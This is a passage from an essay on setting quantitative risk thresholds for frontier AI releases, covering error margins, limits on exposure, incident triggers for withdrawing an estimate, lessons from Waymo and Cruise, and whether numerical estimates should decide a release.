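The estimate also needs a margin for model error. If the threshold is 1 in 1,000 per year and the estimate could be 12 times too low, the estimate should be below 1 in 12,000. The estimate of 1 in 10,000 in the power-grid example would not meet that limit. The margin also lowers the capability threshold. With the other factors fixed, the estimated risk reaches 1 in 1,000 when 50% of attackers who get past the safeguards break into the network. With the margin, the company would have to act at about 4%. The margin covers only errors in the factors that the experts listed. By the formula for flawed arguments, a small chance that they missed a whole scenario can add more to the risk than everything they calculated.

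OpenAI has applied a different kind of margin by treating a model as having crossed a capability threshold when the company couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. This makes sense given OpenAI's view that its tests show the least a model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it.

A third requirement is to limit exposure, as Cruise did when it stopped left turns and Waymo when it left the freeways. An AI company can do the same by releasing a model first to a few vetted users, and xAI's current framework includes this option. The limit should be in the same units as the threshold. With a billion conversations a day, a one-in-a-billion chance of serious harm per conversation would mean about one such harm every day, though it sounds as strict as the rule for aircraft. A company that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, gives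 up all control over exposure because nobody can recall the copies people have already made. Waymo, by contrast, can correct the software on its cars within weeks.

Finally, the company should name in advance the incidents that would make it withdraw its estimate. OpenAI documents foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk may no longer hold, and xAI may reassess a model after a serious incident, but neither publishes a list of numerical triggers. In the power-grid example, the company assumed that 10% of groups would get past the safeguards. If that were right, four or more of the first ten groups it detected would have done so only about once in 80 times, so seeing this would be a reason to withdraw the estimate. Detected groups aren't a random sample, and the most skilled ones may never be noticed, so passing this check is weaker evidence than failing it.

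### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

Waymo's cars have had enough injury crashes for analysts to measure the rate well, and most of the company's software faults were discovered without anyone being killed. AI companies can't learn about catastrophic harms this way. Ten years without a catastrophe would show with 95% confidence only that the risk was below 26% per year, and showing that it was below 1 in 10,000 per year would take about 30,000 years without one. These calculations also assume that the risk stays the same from year to year, but AI models change every few months.

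Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm instead. This should work well for phishing and fraud, which are so common that researchers can check a forecast against what happened a few months later. It may also work for the first steps of a rare attack, such as when groups get past the safeguards. It works worst for the last steps. Engineers can predict road deaths from serious injuries because both come from similar collisions, but researchers can learn little from a thousand small thefts by hackers about whether a power cut would kill 1,000 people.

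Attackers, unlike road conditions, look for a system's weaknesses. If a company publishes the scenarios it has covered, some attackers will choose one it hasn't. Flaws in AI models can also be used on a larger scale. Two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup, but millions of people can use the same flaw in an AI model on the same day.

These differences make AI estimates less reliable than those for cars, which is a reason for larger margins and tighter limits on exposure. The lessons from cars are still relevant. Engineers missed the case of a pickup towed at an angle even after millions of miles of driving, so experts who have never seen an AI-enabled catastrophe have probably missed something too.

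### Should the number decide?

Koessler and colleagues argue that thresholds should inform decisions but not settle them as long as risk estimates remain unreliable. An estimate that may be wrong by a factor of 243 can't distinguish a safe model from one well above the limit, and a precise-looking figure can make a company's preferred decision seem better supported than it is. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* expresses a similar doubt about whole arguments for safety. It treats the rigour of aviation and nuclear power as a distant goal, because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to anticipate.

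The opposite conclusion is that judgement without numbers contains the same errors and makes them harder to see. A company that calls the remaining risk "acceptable" has still made assumptions about how many attackers there are and how often they succeed. Two directors may both call a risk acceptable when one is thinking of a 1 in a million chance and the other of 1 in 100. Nobody can later check whether they were right, as with Waymo's return to the freeways. Jackson and colleagues argue that thresholds should be quantitative and include uncertainty, so that people can tell when a model is getting close to one.

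The second argument is the stronger reason to publish an estimate, and the first is the stronger reason not to approve a release on a low estimate alone. Both are compatible with a rule that treats high and low estimates differently. If the upper end of the range is above the threshold, the company has to delay the release, reduce the risk or convince an outside reviewer that the estimate is wrong. If the whole range is below the threshold, the company still has to pass its capability tests and limit the first release. This rule will sometimes delay a safe model. But companies have an incentive to estimate low, and most of the forecasters in Todd's study expected too little progress, so risk estimates are probably too low more often than too high.

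Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they compared, including aviation, nuclear power and finance, use both probabilities and firm requirements for certain events, whatever the calculated probability of those events. AI developers can't yet prove much about how their models will behave, so Touzet and colleagues want more research on verifiable systems, which is the aim of guaranteed safe AI. Until that research succeeds, firm requirements can apply to the environment a model runs in. For example, a rule could require developers to cut off a model's internet access during risky tests, and an inspector could check this without estimating any probability.
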